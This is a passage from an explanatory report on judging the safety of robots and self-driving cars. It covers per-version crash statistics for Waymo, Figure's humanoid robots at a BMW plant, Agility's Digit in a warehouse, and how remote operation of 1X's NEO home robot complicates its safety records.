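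Totals over many miles also dilute the effect of a bad version. If the school bus release had doubled Waymo's injury rate over the 18 million miles driven on that release, it would have caused about 12 extra injury crashes. Chance alone could move the total of about 182 by 25 or more in either direction. Developers and regulators therefore need crash counts and mileage for each version, and need to look for specific kinds of failure as well as the average rate.

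### Factories, warehouses and homes

Humanoid robots and arms with learned controllers have no equivalent of the federal crash reports for cars. US employers must report deaths and certain severe injuries at work, but no general rule requires them to publish how many hours their robots ran or how often someone had to help. Most of the figures come from the companies that sell the robots.

Figure, a US maker of humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or about one part every 50 seconds. Figure's targets, which are not measured results, were more than 99% correct placements and no interventions per shift. At exactly 99%, the robots would have misplaced about 900 parts.

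The months of work also exposed wear. Figure reported that the forearm failed most often, because of its tightly packed wiring and moving joints, and redesigned it for the next model. A test rig that bent a forearm continuously could have found this sooner if it reproduced the heat and movements of the real job.

Even if all 1,250 hours had passed without an injury, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate would be one per 417 hours. The evidence is weaker still when barriers separate people from the robot. Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its two-legged robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Digit worked in an area separated from people, so the count is some evidence of reliability but almost none of what happens when a worker steps in front of the robot.

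Remote control makes home robots especially hard to assess. When 1X, a maker of humanoid robots, opened orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it planned for employees to operate the robot remotely for chores it could not yet do alone. A video of NEO loading a dishwasher may therefore show the skill of a remote operator. For its records to be useful, a company would have to log whether a person or the policy was controlling the robot at every moment, and report failures and injuries separately for the hours when the policy worked alone.
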